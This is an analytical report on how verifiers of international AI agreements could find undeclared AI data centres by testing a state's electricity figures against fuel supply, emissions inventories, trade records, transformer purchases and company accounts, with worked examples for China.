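# Cross-checking a State's Electricity Figures Against Its Other Records to Find Hidden Load

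## Why an outside verifier would compare electricity figures with other records

Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would cap or ban the training of the most powerful AI systems. Any such agreement needs a way for one government to find out whether another is running an undeclared AI data centre. These buildings use a lot of electricity, so a country's electricity figures are an obvious place to look. In many countries, though, the state owns the utility that meters electricity and runs the office that publishes the totals, so a government hiding a data centre can rewrite both the meter readings and the totals. An outside verifier can still test the figures against other records, such as those of the gas the country bought abroad, the metal its smelters sold or the transformers that foreign factories shipped to it. The verifier is looking for *hidden load*, which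 is electricity use that a state leaves out of its reported figures or reports as something else.

### Power, energy and the size of an AI data centre

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured for large sites in megawatts (MW). Energy is the amount it uses over a period, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws a constant 100 MW for a year (8,760 hours) uses 876,000 MWh, or about 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh). Satellite images and building permits give evidence of a site's power, while national statistics mostly record annual energy, so a verifier must know how steadily the site runs to convert between the two.

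AI data centres draw power very steadily. Steadiness is usually measured by the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of around 0.5, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a study of how to find undeclared AI chips from grid data. In one collection of measured buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts (kW), Parshall found that only 6 of 796 had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. Chips used for training run around the clock, so their yearly energy use is close to their power multiplied by 8,760 hours.

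Analysts express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. The chip is rated at 700 watts. Parshall puts it at about 1 kW in practice with its share of the server's processors, memory and fans, and cooling brings that to roughly 1.6 kW at the building's meter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the common rule of thumb that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW. This is slightly low for actual H100s with cooling, but more accurate for newer chips, which do more computation per watt.

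The largest sites are now about a hundred times that size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site of Anthropic and Amazon first, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, followed by Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego averages about 800 MW. The site figures cover the "IT power" that the sites can already draw, which is the electricity for computing equipment before cooling. At full use, New Carlisle's computing equipment alone would take about 9 TWh a year. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is fast compared with the yearly release of official statistics.

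Announced sizes are larger still, but a verifier should handle them with care because only the operating load burns fuel or shows up in a year's accounts. In *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, Deutscher (2026) reported a lease for a 10,000 MW campus, about ten times the size of the largest site now running. In China, the energy company Envision opened a campus at Ulanqab in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2,000 MW, according to Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026). The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* gives the same campus as 800 MW, with 120 MW delivered so far.

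Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw large, steady loads just as data centres do, so size and steadiness alone do not identify a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a 10 MW data centre is hard to distinguish from these other users even when the utility can see its consumption. American statisticians have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

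### Why utility data are not enough

Utilities are good at finding hidden load when they want to. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as a data centre drawing a steady 100 MW would use. The theft was spread over some 4,000 sites at its peak. Parshall recounts that the utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amounts that customers' meters recorded, used the gaps to locate the illegal loads, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

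State ownership is not a problem in itself, since BC Hydro is publicly owned. The method worked because the company that owned the meters was the one being deceived. A company that is itself deceiving outsiders can delete a customer, lower a reading or invent a factory, and an outsider who receives its data has no second meter to check them against. Parshall limits his conclusions to the domestic case, in which the investigator trusts the measurements.

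An outside verifier can still rely on the fact that electricity has to come from somewhere and, in most uses, has to produce something. Parshall gives a small example of a factory with its own power plant that secretly feeds a 32 MW cluster of chips. No retail meter registers the cluster, but the factory must now either sell less surplus electricity to the grid or make less of its product. In the United States, the grid operator meters those sales, the plant reports its generation every month, and the product appears in production statistics and emissions reports. To hide the cluster, the owner has to falsify several of these records. A state hiding a much larger site faces a similar problem with its fuel imports, emissions inventories, equipment purchases and company accounts.

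The state also writes many of those other records, and could in principle make them all agree with its electricity figures. Most of the comparison's value as evidence therefore comes from *independent records*, which the state neither writes nor can alter, and which nobody has calculated from the state's own figures. Customs data from a country that exports gas to the state are independent, but an international database that reprints the state's answers to a questionnaire is not, even if its publisher is reputable.

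Economists already make comparisons of this kind. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) cites work that compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and took the discrepancy as a sign that the growth was exaggerated. That work used energy figures to check growth figures. A verifier looking for hidden load has to check the energy figures themselves against other records, and so cannot assume they are accurate.

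### The terms of the comparison

An *energy balance* is a table that compares a country's energy supply, by fuel, with its conversion and use over a year. For natural gas, it might show 10 million tonnes supplied, with 6 million going to power stations and 4 million to factories and homes. The *residual* is the difference between the two sides. If a country reports 104 TWh of electricity supplied and only 100 TWh used or lost in the wires, the residual is 4 TWh. National tables list it as the "statistical difference", and it appears even when the reporting is honest, because statisticians collect supply and use figures from different sources.

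*Apparent consumption* is an estimate of how much of a fuel a country used, calculated without data from the users. It equals production plus imports minus exports, adjusted for changes in stocks and for fuel sold to international ships and aircraft. A country that mines 50 million tonnes of coal, imports 10 million, exports 5 million and adds 2 million to its stockpiles has an apparent consumption of 53 million tonnes. *Mirror statistics* are trading partners' records of their trade with a country. If a country reports buying 3 million tonnes of coal from a neighbour, but the neighbour's customs office recorded 5 million tonnes exported to that country, the difference of 2 million tonnes needs explaining.

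### Omission and relabelling

Suppose a country runs a secret 500 MW data centre, big enough for perhaps 300,000 to 500,000 H100s, that uses about 4.4 TWh a year. The country trades no electricity with its neighbours. The first column of figures below shows its true electricity accounts, and the other columns show three ways of falsifying them.

| TWh in the year | True accounts | Load deleted, nothing else changed | Omission | Relabelling |
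|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 104.4 | 104.4 | 100.0 | 104.4 |
| Aluminium smelters | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Secret data centre | 4.4 | – | – | – |
| All other users | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Losses in the network | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Residual | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A careless government would only delete the data centre from the table, leaving a residual of 4.4 TWh that anyone with the table can compute. A government that expects outsiders to add up the columns will avoid leaving this residual, which it can do in two ways.

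*Omission* means leaving out both the load and the generation that feeds it. The electricity table still balances, so the gap can't be found from that table alone. But if a gas-fired plant supplied the missing 4.4 TWh, the country burned gas that its reported generation does not explain, and apparent consumption or mirror statistics may reveal the excess. A site with its own wind or solar farm burns no fuel and escapes that check, though someone still had to supply the turbines or panels. Such arrangements are no longer unusual. The Ulanqab campus, for example, takes more than 80% of its electricity from directly connected green sources, according to the company statement in Global Times.

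*Relabelling* means reporting the true total but crediting the electricity to another user or to losses. The fuel accounts then match the generation figures, because both are true, so a verifier who checked only fuel would find nothing wrong. The false entry is in the record of where the electricity went. If the state credited 4.4 TWh of hidden load to smelters that used 10 TWh, their reported 14.4 TWh should have produced far more aluminium than they made. Had the state put the 4.4 TWh under losses instead, the loss rate would have risen from under 8% of generation to almost 12%, which would also need explaining.

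A check against fuel records can therefore reveal omitted load but not relabelled load, while a check against industrial output can reveal relabelled load but not omitted load. A state may also hide part of the load by each method, which makes both discrepancies smaller.

### What proposals for AI agreements say about power data

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found some form of power monitoring in five. The proposals differ considerably in their data sources. Wasil and colleagues class energy monitoring among the methods a country can use without the suspect's permission, and suggest either stealing grid data through espionage or placing devices that measure activity on the grid. Stolen internal data would let a verifier check the published figures, unless the utility also keeps a false set internally. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues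 (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rely partly on satellites, which can detect the transmission lines that feed a large site. They add that electricity data are less sensitive than most intelligence and so "more readily shareable". This helps parties who already trust the data, but it does not establish that a suspected state has shared its real figures.

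These writers worry most about covert generation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume the adversary is a well-resourced state. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could plausibly power a large cluster in secret. Smaller clusters are easier still to supply secretly, since a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and a state could train one model across many such sites. They conclude that verifiers should mainly track the chips, whose supply chain is narrow, and not count on finding the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation and that off-grid generation defeats it at any scale. Both objections are good ones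 against reading meters, but they have less force against a comparison with fuel or equipment records, because an off-grid plant needs fuel or machinery too. Even so, a 6 MW site would be a very small entry in any national account.

Other proposals put the meter inside a data centre that the verifier already knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes power meters as one of several sensors for estimating how much computation a declared site performs. Scher and Thiergart describe "power accounting", which compares a site's actual power draw with what its declared chips should need. Monitoring a known site is a different task from searching a country for undeclared ones, and it is hard. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly, even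 with a meter that nobody can forge.

The proposals cover outright falsification only briefly. Baker and colleagues take state-organised deception seriously enough to assume that chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies might all collude with their government. They treat financial audits and information from data-centre suppliers only as supplements, and warn that a state could forge the documents in an audit, though whistleblowers would make this harder. They add that tracing power plants to all their uses may be difficult. Scher and colleagues name deliberate concealment by states as a critical concern. They suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to make sure that none has been converted into a data centre, which comes close to a test for relabelling. Their ratings of power monitoring are more confident than this discussion would suggest. They rate it very useful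 for international verification of clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory.

Wasil and colleagues list customs data and financial intelligence alongside energy monitoring, and recommend checking financial records against customs records, but they don't include electricity figures in that comparison. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

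## Mapping the accounts that a hidden load would disturb

To test an electricity figure, a verifier needs to know which other figures depend on it. A simple way to find them is to draw a diagram with a box for each record, such as coal mined, coal burned, electricity generated or electricity used by an industry. A line joins any two records connected by a *balance identity*, an equation that true records must satisfy. If a government changes one record, the equations connected to it no longer hold, and the government usually has to change the connected records to make them hold again.

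### The identities

Six identities cover most of the diagram:

- generation + net imports = use + losses
- fuel burned in power stations = generation × heat rate
- apparent consumption of a fuel = fuel burned in power stations + other uses
- CO2 emitted = fuel burned × carbon factor
- generation = generating capacity × running hours
- payments = energy sold × tariff

Two of these are simple sums, which hold because energy and fuel do not appear or vanish. The UK government's *Energy balance methodology note* therefore bases its balances on the first law of thermodynamics.

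The other four contain a ratio. The heat rate is the fuel a power station needs for each kilowatt-hour (kWh), and the carbon factor is the CO2 released per unit of fuel. Running hours are the hours a plant would have needed to produce its year's output at full power. The tariff is the price per kWh. A state usually reports these ratios too, which gives it some room to adjust them. If its power stations burned more coal than their reported output explains, it can claim that they have become less efficient. Physics limits these adjustments, since no power station can put out more energy than its fuel contained. The International Energy Agency's *Understanding and using the energy balance* treats apparent energy gains and large losses in conversion as possible signs of bad data.

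A sample table in *What we can learn from an energy balance* (2019), a set of slides from the United Nations Statistics Division, shows how to calculate the residual. The rows are flows, such as imports or losses, and the columns are energy products. Entries are in terajoules (TJ), and 3,600 TJ equal one terawatt-hour. In the electricity column, "Country Z" produced 12,611 TJ, imported 6,329 and exported 11, so its supply was 18,929 TJ. The energy industry used 140 TJ and the network lost 4,734, which left 14,055 TJ for everyone else. Recorded consumption was 14,026 TJ, which leaves a residual of 29 TJ, or about 8 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a 1 MW site uses in a year.

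A common unit also lets a verifier follow energy from one column to another. When a power station burns coal, energy leaves the coal column and a smaller amount enters the electricity column. To connect the table to trade records, the verifier can use the United Nations classification of energy products, which includes links to the Harmonized System codes that customs offices use.

### A 1 GW load fed by coal

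Suppose a data centre in China draws a steady 1,000 MW, or 1 gigawatt (GW), which is close to the power of the computing equipment at New Carlisle. Over a year, the data centre uses 8.76 TWh. Suppose also that its electricity comes from a coal plant next door, so almost nothing is lost on the way. China is a convenient example because it burns a lot of coal and its official bodies publish most of the ratios.

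**Fuel.** Chinese statisticians measure fuel in tonnes of coal equivalent (tce), meaning tonnes of a notional standard coal that contains 29.31 gigajoules (GJ) per tonne. In 2025 the country's thermal power stations used 301.9 grams of standard coal for each kWh they supplied, according to a machine translation of the China Electricity Council's annual report in Zhitongcaijing's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026). At that rate, the load needs about 2.64 million tce. One kWh of electricity contains the energy of only 122.9 grams of standard coal, so the power station turns about 41% of the fuel's energy into electricity. If the electricity came through the public grid instead, with the national average loss of 4.23%, all the upstream figures would be about 4% higher.

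**Mining and freight.** A tonne of raw coal typically holds 5 million kilocalories, against 7 million for a tonne of standard coal, according to *A Guide to China's Energy Statistics* (Sinton and Fridley, 2001). At the resulting conventional factor of 0.7143, 2.64 million tonnes of standard coal equals 3.7 million tonnes of raw coal, or about one 10,000-tonne train a day. That amount is less than 0.1% of the 4.83 billion tonnes that China's larger mines produced in 2025, according to *Energy Production in December 2025* (National Bureau of Statistics, 2026).

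**Emissions.** The Chinese government calculates a power station's CO2 emissions by multiplying the fuel burned by its energy content, its carbon content per unit of energy and the share of carbon that oxidises, and then by 44/12, the weight of a CO2 molecule relative to its carbon atom. The load's fuel contains about 77.5 million GJ. Coal typically contains about 26 kg of carbon per GJ, and nearly all of it oxidises, so the plant emits about 7.3 million tonnes of CO2.

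A shorter method is to multiply the electricity by an official emission factor. The Electricity Council's report gives a factor of 823 grams per kWh for 2025, which yields 7.2 million tonnes. This is slightly too low, because the factor applies to all the electricity a plant generates, including what it uses to run its own pumps and fans. Coal plants typically use around 5% of their output this way, so the plant must generate about 9.2 TWh to deliver 8.76 TWh. Applying the factor to 9.2 TWh gives 7.6 million tonnes. The factor also averages over different kinds of thermal plant, so none of these estimates is exact.

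A verifier must not confuse gross generation, which includes the electricity a plant uses itself, with net supply, which excludes it. Sinton and Fridley note that China's headline generation figures are usually gross, whereas the 301.9 grams applies to net supply. Multiplying gross generation by 301.9 grams would overstate the coal needed by about 5%. Across China's whole coal fleet, that error would equal the fuel for some thirty of these data centres.

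**Generating plant.** China had 1,190 GW of coal plants at the end of 2024, and they ran for an average of 4,628 hours that year, according to the China Electricity Council's annual review, *2024 年电力行业经济运行报告*. At that average, supplying the load would take about 1.9 GW of plant. The state wouldn't need to build new plants, because the existing fleet could produce the same electricity by running about seven hours longer in the year. The fleet has the spare capacity to do this, as new coal plants are pushing down its running hours, according to Carbon Brief's *Rush for new coal in China hits record high in 2025*.

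**Transformers.** Engineers rate transformers in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), and a 1 GW site needs somewhat more than 1 million kVA, plus spares. The Electricity Council's review records 321 million kVA of new transformer capacity at 220 kilovolts and above in 2024, so the site would be about 0.3% of that year's additions.

**Payments.** The average user-side settlement price in Guangdong's electricity market was 0.380 yuan per kWh in 2025, according to the Guangdong Power Exchange Center (2026). At that price, the hidden load's electricity costs 3.3 billion yuan a year before network charges. By comparison, the three grid companies took in 4.95 trillion yuan in 2025. If one company owns both the power station and the data centre, no electricity sale needs to appear in anyone's accounts, though it still has to pay for the coal.

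**Use by sector.** In October 2026 the load would have used 0.74 TWh. Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026) reports that China's internet data services used 9.9 TWh that month, 34.7% more than a year earlier, and that manufacturing, mining and construction used 579 TWh. A data centre of this size would make up about 7.5% of its own category if labelled honestly, but 0.13% of the manufacturing, mining and construction total if relabelled as industry.

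The state could also report all the coal, omit the electricity, and hide the discrepancy in the heat rate. The reported average for thermal plants would rise by less than half a gram of coal per kWh. The Electricity Council reported a fall of 0.6 grams in 2025, which implies a figure of 302.5 for 2024. The National Energy Administration's *China's Experience on Energy Transition and Energy Efficiency Enhancement in Electricity Generation* (2025) gives 303.2 for the same year. These two official figures differ by 0.7 grams, which is more than the hidden load would add.

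### Smaller areas and matching definitions

The same load is much easier to see in the accounts of a province or city. Shanghai used 208.9 TWh in 2025, according to the city's report on its power supply, *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025 年度）* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2026). The example load would be about 4% of that, compared with 0.08% of the national total. A verifier with a rough idea of where a site might be should therefore draw the diagram for that region as well.

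Regional accounts also add lines to the diagram, because they have to sum to the national total. Sinton and Fridley describe a Chinese system in which township and county offices collect returns from companies, higher offices add them up, and provincial bureaus prepare their own energy balances. A government could falsify the county return and let the change carry through to the national total, but then local officials would have to know about it or be deceived too. If it changed only the national table, the provinces would no longer add up to it. The provinces' figures should also agree with each other, because about a fifth of China's electricity crosses a provincial border, and one province's recorded exports should match its neighbours' recorded imports after losses.

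Before treating a difference between two records as suspicious, the verifier should check that they cover the same things. China's monthly coal figures cover only industrial enterprises above a certain size. The running hours in Mysteel's *NEA* (2026) cover only power stations of 6 MW or more, so a small private generator could be missing from that series without anyone having falsified the data.

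It also helps to write out the whole accounting identity rather than compare only two of its terms. China's thermal generation fell by 1% in 2025 while its coal output reached a record, according to The Standard's *Renewables push China's fossil-fuelled power into first annual drop in 10 years* (2026). Lower coal imports, growing stockpiles or greater use by chemical plants could explain the difference without any unreported power stations. Apparent consumption accounts for imports and changes in stocks, and the verifier has to compare it with every use of coal, including the chemical plants.

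### Who writes each record, and which ones a false account must change

The table below lists the traces of the 1 GW load and the bodies that write each record in China. The last two columns show whether the state would have to falsify each record to hide the load by omission or by relabelling.

| Record | Trace of the load in a year | Who writes it | Omission | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
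| Fuel burned in power stations | 2.64 million tce | Power companies, then the statistics bureau | Must change | Stays true |
| Mining | 3.7 million tonnes of raw coal | Mines, then the statistics bureau | Can stay true if the state credits the coal to another user | Stays true |
| Rail freight | About 370 trains of 10,000 tonnes | The state railway | Total can stay true, but the destination may have to change | Stays true |
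| Emissions | 7.3 million tonnes of CO2 | The environment ministry and the statistics bureau, from fuel data | Power sector's share must change | Stays true |
| Generating plant | 1.9 GW at average hours, or seven more hours for the whole coal fleet | Power companies, the Electricity Council and the energy administration | Plant or running hours must change | Stays true |
| Transformers | Over 1 million kVA | Grid companies and manufacturers | The site's own substation must disappear or get a false purpose | Total stays true, but the customer's name may be false |
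| Company revenue | 3.3 billion yuan | Power and grid companies, with their auditors | Any recorded sale must disappear or get another description | Total can stay true, but the customer is false |
| Electricity use by sector | 8.76 TWh | Grid companies, then the energy administration | Must change | Must change |

Unlike the other records, company accounts have named people who answer for them. For example, GD Power (2026), a state-controlled electricity company listed in Shanghai, states in the summary of its 2025 annual report that its directors guarantee the contents and accept individual and joint liability for them, and that an accounting firm gave the accounts a clean opinion. Falsifying such a report therefore involves more people than altering a statistical table. However, an auditor mainly checks the money and may have no reason to ask whether a paying customer that calls itself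 a factory is really a data centre.

A state that omits the electricity still has to account for 3.7 million tonnes of coal, and the mining row depends on how it does so. If it reports that the coal was never mined, it also has to change its mining, freight and emissions records. If it reports the mining truthfully but falsely attributes the coal to steelworks, cement kilns or household stoves, the national totals for mining and emissions stay true and only the division of coal among users is false. A verifier who compares coal supply with total coal use will then find nothing wrong, and has to check whether the steelworks made enough steel for the coal they supposedly burned. Household stoves are harder to check. When Sinton and Fridley wrote, China had no records for a large part of the coal sold to rural households, so statisticians estimated it from surveys and the output of small mines.

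Changing one record without the others can leave a large gap. In 1998 the Chinese government began closing small coal mines, many of which reopened in secret and stopped reporting their output, while coal users kept reporting what they burned. By 1999 the residual in the national coal balance exceeded 200 million tonnes, up from several tens of millions in earlier years. Sinton and Fridley attribute almost all of it to unreported mining. The mine owners could not change the consumption figures to match, but a central government could have.

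### Why relabelling leaves the upstream records true

Relabelling leaves the sum of use and losses unchanged, so neither the fuel check nor any other upstream check can detect it. Generation depends only on that sum and on net imports, so the state can report its generation truthfully, along with the fuel burned, the coal mined and moved by rail, and the CO2 emitted by its power stations. Better coal data or a perfect measurement of the country's CO2 would not help, because the verifier would only be confirming true figures.

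Exposing relabelled load takes an equation that contains one user's consumption separately from the total:

- a user's electricity = its output × electricity per unit of output

Sinton and Fridley recommend comparing a sector's energy use with its output and energy intensity (energy per unit of output) as a simple check on Chinese statistics. Aluminium smelting takes roughly 13.5 MWh per tonne, so smelters credited with 8.76 TWh should have produced about 650,000 tonnes of metal, which somebody should have bought, shipped or stored.

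A careful government would avoid attributing the hidden load to smelters and would pick a category of user whose output nobody measures. Chinese households used 1,588 TWh in 2025, according to China Information News (2026), the statistics bureau's newspaper, and the example load would add about half a percent. Attributing the load to grid losses would raise the national loss rate from 4.23% to about 4.3%, a smaller change than the fall of 0.14 percentage points that the Electricity Council reported for 2025. Vehicle charging is another candidate. It used 18.6 TWh in Xinhua's figures for October 2026, 59.4% more than a year earlier, so an extra 0.74 TWh could pass as growth. A verifier would then need separate evidence of how many electric vehicles there were and how far people drove them. A verifier should list these categories in advance, with the output record for each and the body that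 writes it, because relabelling is hardest to detect in categories without an independent output record.

Relabelling can also happen without anyone lying. Sinton and Fridley describe companies that reported all their energy use under their main line of business, and some large steel companies also ran housing, schools and hotels. In one study they cite, removing these activities from the 1996 steel figures and making some other corrections lowered the sector's energy total by nearly 24%. Under the same rule, electricity used by a data centre on a steel company's land would be counted as steelmaking. Before accusing a state of relabelling, a verifier should find out what its reporting rules required.

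### Agreement by construction

Many of the lines in the diagram connect records that cannot be used to test each other, because statisticians calculated one figure from the other or copied both from the same source. Such records would agree even if the original figure were false.

China's energy balance takes its imports and exports from customs statistics, according to the notes to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Production and Consumption of Energy*. A match between coal imports in the balance and in Chinese customs data therefore shows only that someone copied the number correctly. The useful comparison is with the customs records of the countries that sold the coal. Even then, figures may differ for innocent reasons because countries define imports and exports differently. For example, the bureau counts fuel that Chinese ships and aircraft take on abroad as an import, so an exporter's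 oil figures may not match China's.

Emissions figures are similar. The Chinese government's method for electricity emission factors takes the fuel burned and the electricity generated from the statistics bureau's energy yearbook, and electricity trade between regions from the Electricity Council's yearbook. An inventory built this way cannot reveal missing coal, since the same coal is missing from its inputs. Falsifying it also takes no extra effort, because the official formula produces a lower emissions figure once the state lowers the fuel figure. One false figure can force the state to falsify others only if those others are not calculated from it. Air-quality or satellite measurements could serve as an independent check if their analysts did not start from the official inventory.

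Running hours can mislead in the same way because statisticians calculate them by dividing generation by capacity. Multiplying them by capacity therefore only recovers the reported generation. For China in 2024, 1,440 GW of thermal capacity multiplied by 4,400 average running hours gives 6,336 TWh, very close to the country's reported thermal generation. The calculation tests the reported figure only when someone outside the state supplies part of the data, for example by counting plants or using satellites to observe how often they run. Global Energy Monitor's *繁荣与衰落2026* (2026), an annual survey of the world's coal plants, lists coal capacity by country and status. Even this kind of list is independent only for plants whose existence the compilers confirmed without relying on official permits or company announcements.

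Figures from several foreign publishers can all come from one source. In 2001, Sinton and Fridley found that the IEA, the US Energy Information Administration, BP and the World Bank all based their figures on China on the statistics bureau's tables. More recent analyses often use official inputs too. Carbon Brief's *Coal power drops in China and India for first time* calculates China's coal-fired generation for most of 2025 from the Electricity Council's data on capacity and utilisation. The CO2 estimates in Carbon Brief's *Record surge of clean energy in 2024 halts China's CO2 rise* combine the bureau's production data, Chinese customs data, stock changes from a data company and emission factors from China's national inventory. This is a sensible way to follow trends if the official data are reported honestly, but a verifier who suspects they are not should count all of these publications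 as one source.

A perfect match often suggests that two figures share an origin. In Shanghai's report, the city generated 109.1 TWh in 2025 and received 99.8 TWh from outside, which adds up exactly to its reported use of 208.9 TWh. The report has no separate entry for losses and presents local generation and inflow as the two components of "use", so the match was almost guaranteed.

National figures from different offices match less closely. The Electricity Council's report gives 10.6 trillion kWh generated in 2025 and 10.4 trillion used, a gap of around 200 TWh, more than twenty times the example load. Grid losses at 4.23% would be over 400 TWh, so they do not explain the gap, and China trades too little electricity with its neighbours for exports to account for it. According to the report's notes, the generation figure comes from the statistics bureau and the other electricity figures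 come from the council's own data collection, which suggests a more ordinary reason for the gap.

Once the verifier knows where each number came from, they redraw the diagram, merging boxes that share a source. For a data centre running on Chinese coal, the customs box merges with the trade box, and the fuel box merges with the emissions box. The mines, the railway, the power companies and the grid companies remain separate because each keeps its own books, but the same government can give orders to all of them. Very few of the remaining lines lead outside the country. If the power station burned imported coal or gas instead, the customs office in the seller's country would hold an independent record of the fuel. The same would be true of any transformers the site bought abroad.

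## Checking electricity against fuel supply and emissions

A verifier who knows how much fuel a country had available can estimate how much electricity its power stations should have generated. The verifier starts with apparent fuel consumption, subtracts the fuel that factories, homes and vehicles burned, converts the remainder into electricity and compares the result with reported generation. If the remaining fuel would have generated more electricity than the country reported, this suggests that the country left some generation out of its figures.

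### The calculation

Suppose the imaginary country from earlier, whose secret 500 MW data centre uses 4.4 TWh a year, omits that load and reports only 100 TWh of generation, with 40 TWh from dams and 60 TWh from gas. It has no gas fields, so it imports all its gas by ship as liquefied natural gas.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gas that exporting countries recorded shipping to it | 13.50 million tonnes |
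| Minus gas added to storage | 0.23 million tonnes |
| Apparent consumption | 13.27 million tonnes |
| Minus gas burned by factories and homes | 4.00 million tonnes |
| Gas left for power stations | 9.27 million tonnes |
| Energy in that gas, at 50 GJ per tonne | 463.5 million GJ |
| Expected generation, at a heat rate of 7.2 GJ per MWh | 64.4 TWh |
| Reported generation from gas | 60.0 TWh |
| Unexplained | 4.4 TWh |

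Only the shipping figure comes from outside the country. The state supplies most of the others and can adjust them to explain away the 4.4 TWh. For example, it could claim that factories and homes burned 4.63 million tonnes of gas instead of 4.00 million, or that its power stations turn just under 47% of the gas's energy into electricity instead of 50%. It could also claim to have put another 0.63 million tonnes into storage, but not every year, because the tanks would fill up. A verifier can check the efficiency claim against the age and model of the turbines, and the factory claim against the output of fertiliser plants and other large gas users.

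The same calculation is less precise for coal, because the energy in a tonne of coal varies with its quality and with how much rock has been washed out of it. When China published coal figures in energy units without the tonnages, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) had to estimate this energy content itself. According to the EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015), Chinese coal use in 2014 was flat measured by energy but fell by about 2% measured by weight. Two percent of around 4 billion tonnes is about 80 million tonnes, enough coal to power some twenty 1 GW data centres for a year.

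The verifier must also avoid counting the same fuel twice. Coke is made from coal, so adding a country's coke output to its coal output would overstate supply. The GHG Management Institute's *Basic Emission Processes*, a training course for people who compile emissions inventories, therefore starts the calculation from primary fuels (those found in nature).

### The version in greenhouse gas inventories

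Governments already do much of this work when they report emissions under the Paris Agreement. They estimate CO2 from fuel in two ways. In the *sectoral approach*, they add up the fuel burned by each group of users, such as power stations, steelworks or cars, and multiply it by carbon factors. In the *reference approach*, they start from apparent consumption, calculate how much carbon the fuel contained and subtract the carbon that ended up in products such as asphalt. The reference approach relies on conservation of mass, according to training slides from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Carbon that enters an economy as fuel either reaches the air or remains in, for example, stockpiles, products or ash.

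The gap between the approaches is usually given as a percentage of the sectoral figure:

- gap = (reference estimate − sectoral estimate) ÷ sectoral estimate

The secretariat of the UN climate convention, the UNFCCC, runs an automated test that picks out any fuel for which the estimates differ by more than 5%. The Government of China's *The People's Republic of China First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change* (2024) gives China's overall gap for three years:

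| Million tonnes of CO2 | 2005 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference approach | 5,495 | 9,903 | 10,220 |
| Sectoral approach | 5,784 | 9,661 | 10,095 |
| Gap | −5.0% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

China's emissions are so large that even these small percentage gaps could contain many hidden sites. A 1 GW data centre running on coal accounts for about 7.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year. The 2021 gap of 125 million tonnes equals the emissions of about 17 such sites, and the 2020 gap equals those of about 32. A gap of exactly 5% in 2021 would have equalled the emissions of about 67.

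China attributes the gaps partly to losses in transporting and washing coal, changes in users' stocks, and residuals in its energy balance. It also says that the reference approach mainly counts crude oil, while the sectoral approach counts petrol, diesel and other refined products, which contain different amounts of carbon per unit of energy. These are ordinary explanations. A presentation on China's inventory, hosted by Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies (NIES), lists an explanation of the differences as one of the improvements planned after experts analysed an earlier report.

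Russia's latest figures also needed explaining. UNFCCC's *Report on the simplified review of the national inventory report* (2025) refers to findings from the 5% test on Russia's 2023 data, but warns that automated findings do not necessarily indicate a problem. The review also shows how much fuel can move between categories in a single revision. Russia's 2025 submission reported 39.3 million tonnes of CO2 for 2022 from "stationary" burning in a residual category, for uses that fit nowhere else. Its previous submission, less than four months earlier, had reported 15.4 million tonnes. The increase is about what three coal-fed 1 GW data centres would emit in a year. Estimates for "other transportation" and other manufacturing fell by a combined 23.2 million tonnes, so Russia probably reclassified fuel it had already counted. A state that wanted to hide a generator's fuel could put it in the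 same kind of category.

The comparison can reveal only some kinds of omission. If a state reports its coal supply truthfully but leaves out the coal that a secret power station burned, the reference estimate will exceed the sectoral one. If it reports that coal as used by steelworks instead, both estimates will include it and the gap will not change. If it never reports the mining, both estimates will omit the coal. A relabelled load will not create a gap either, since the power stations' fuel is reported correctly.

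In China's case, the two approaches share much of their data, although the IPCC slides call them independent estimates. China takes the supply figures for the reference approach from its own energy balance, and weights the carbon factors by fuel consumption in the sectoral approach. Comparing the two therefore mostly tests whether the state's figures are consistent with each other.

Foreign experts review the inventories. In *Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review*, Gao, Ma and colleagues describe how seven experts, including one from Russia who covered energy, reviewed China's report in September 2025. The team sent more than 80 questions, including requests for missing information, explanations of methods and links to data. Such questions can expose a careless inconsistency, but the experts still depend on the government for the underlying figures.

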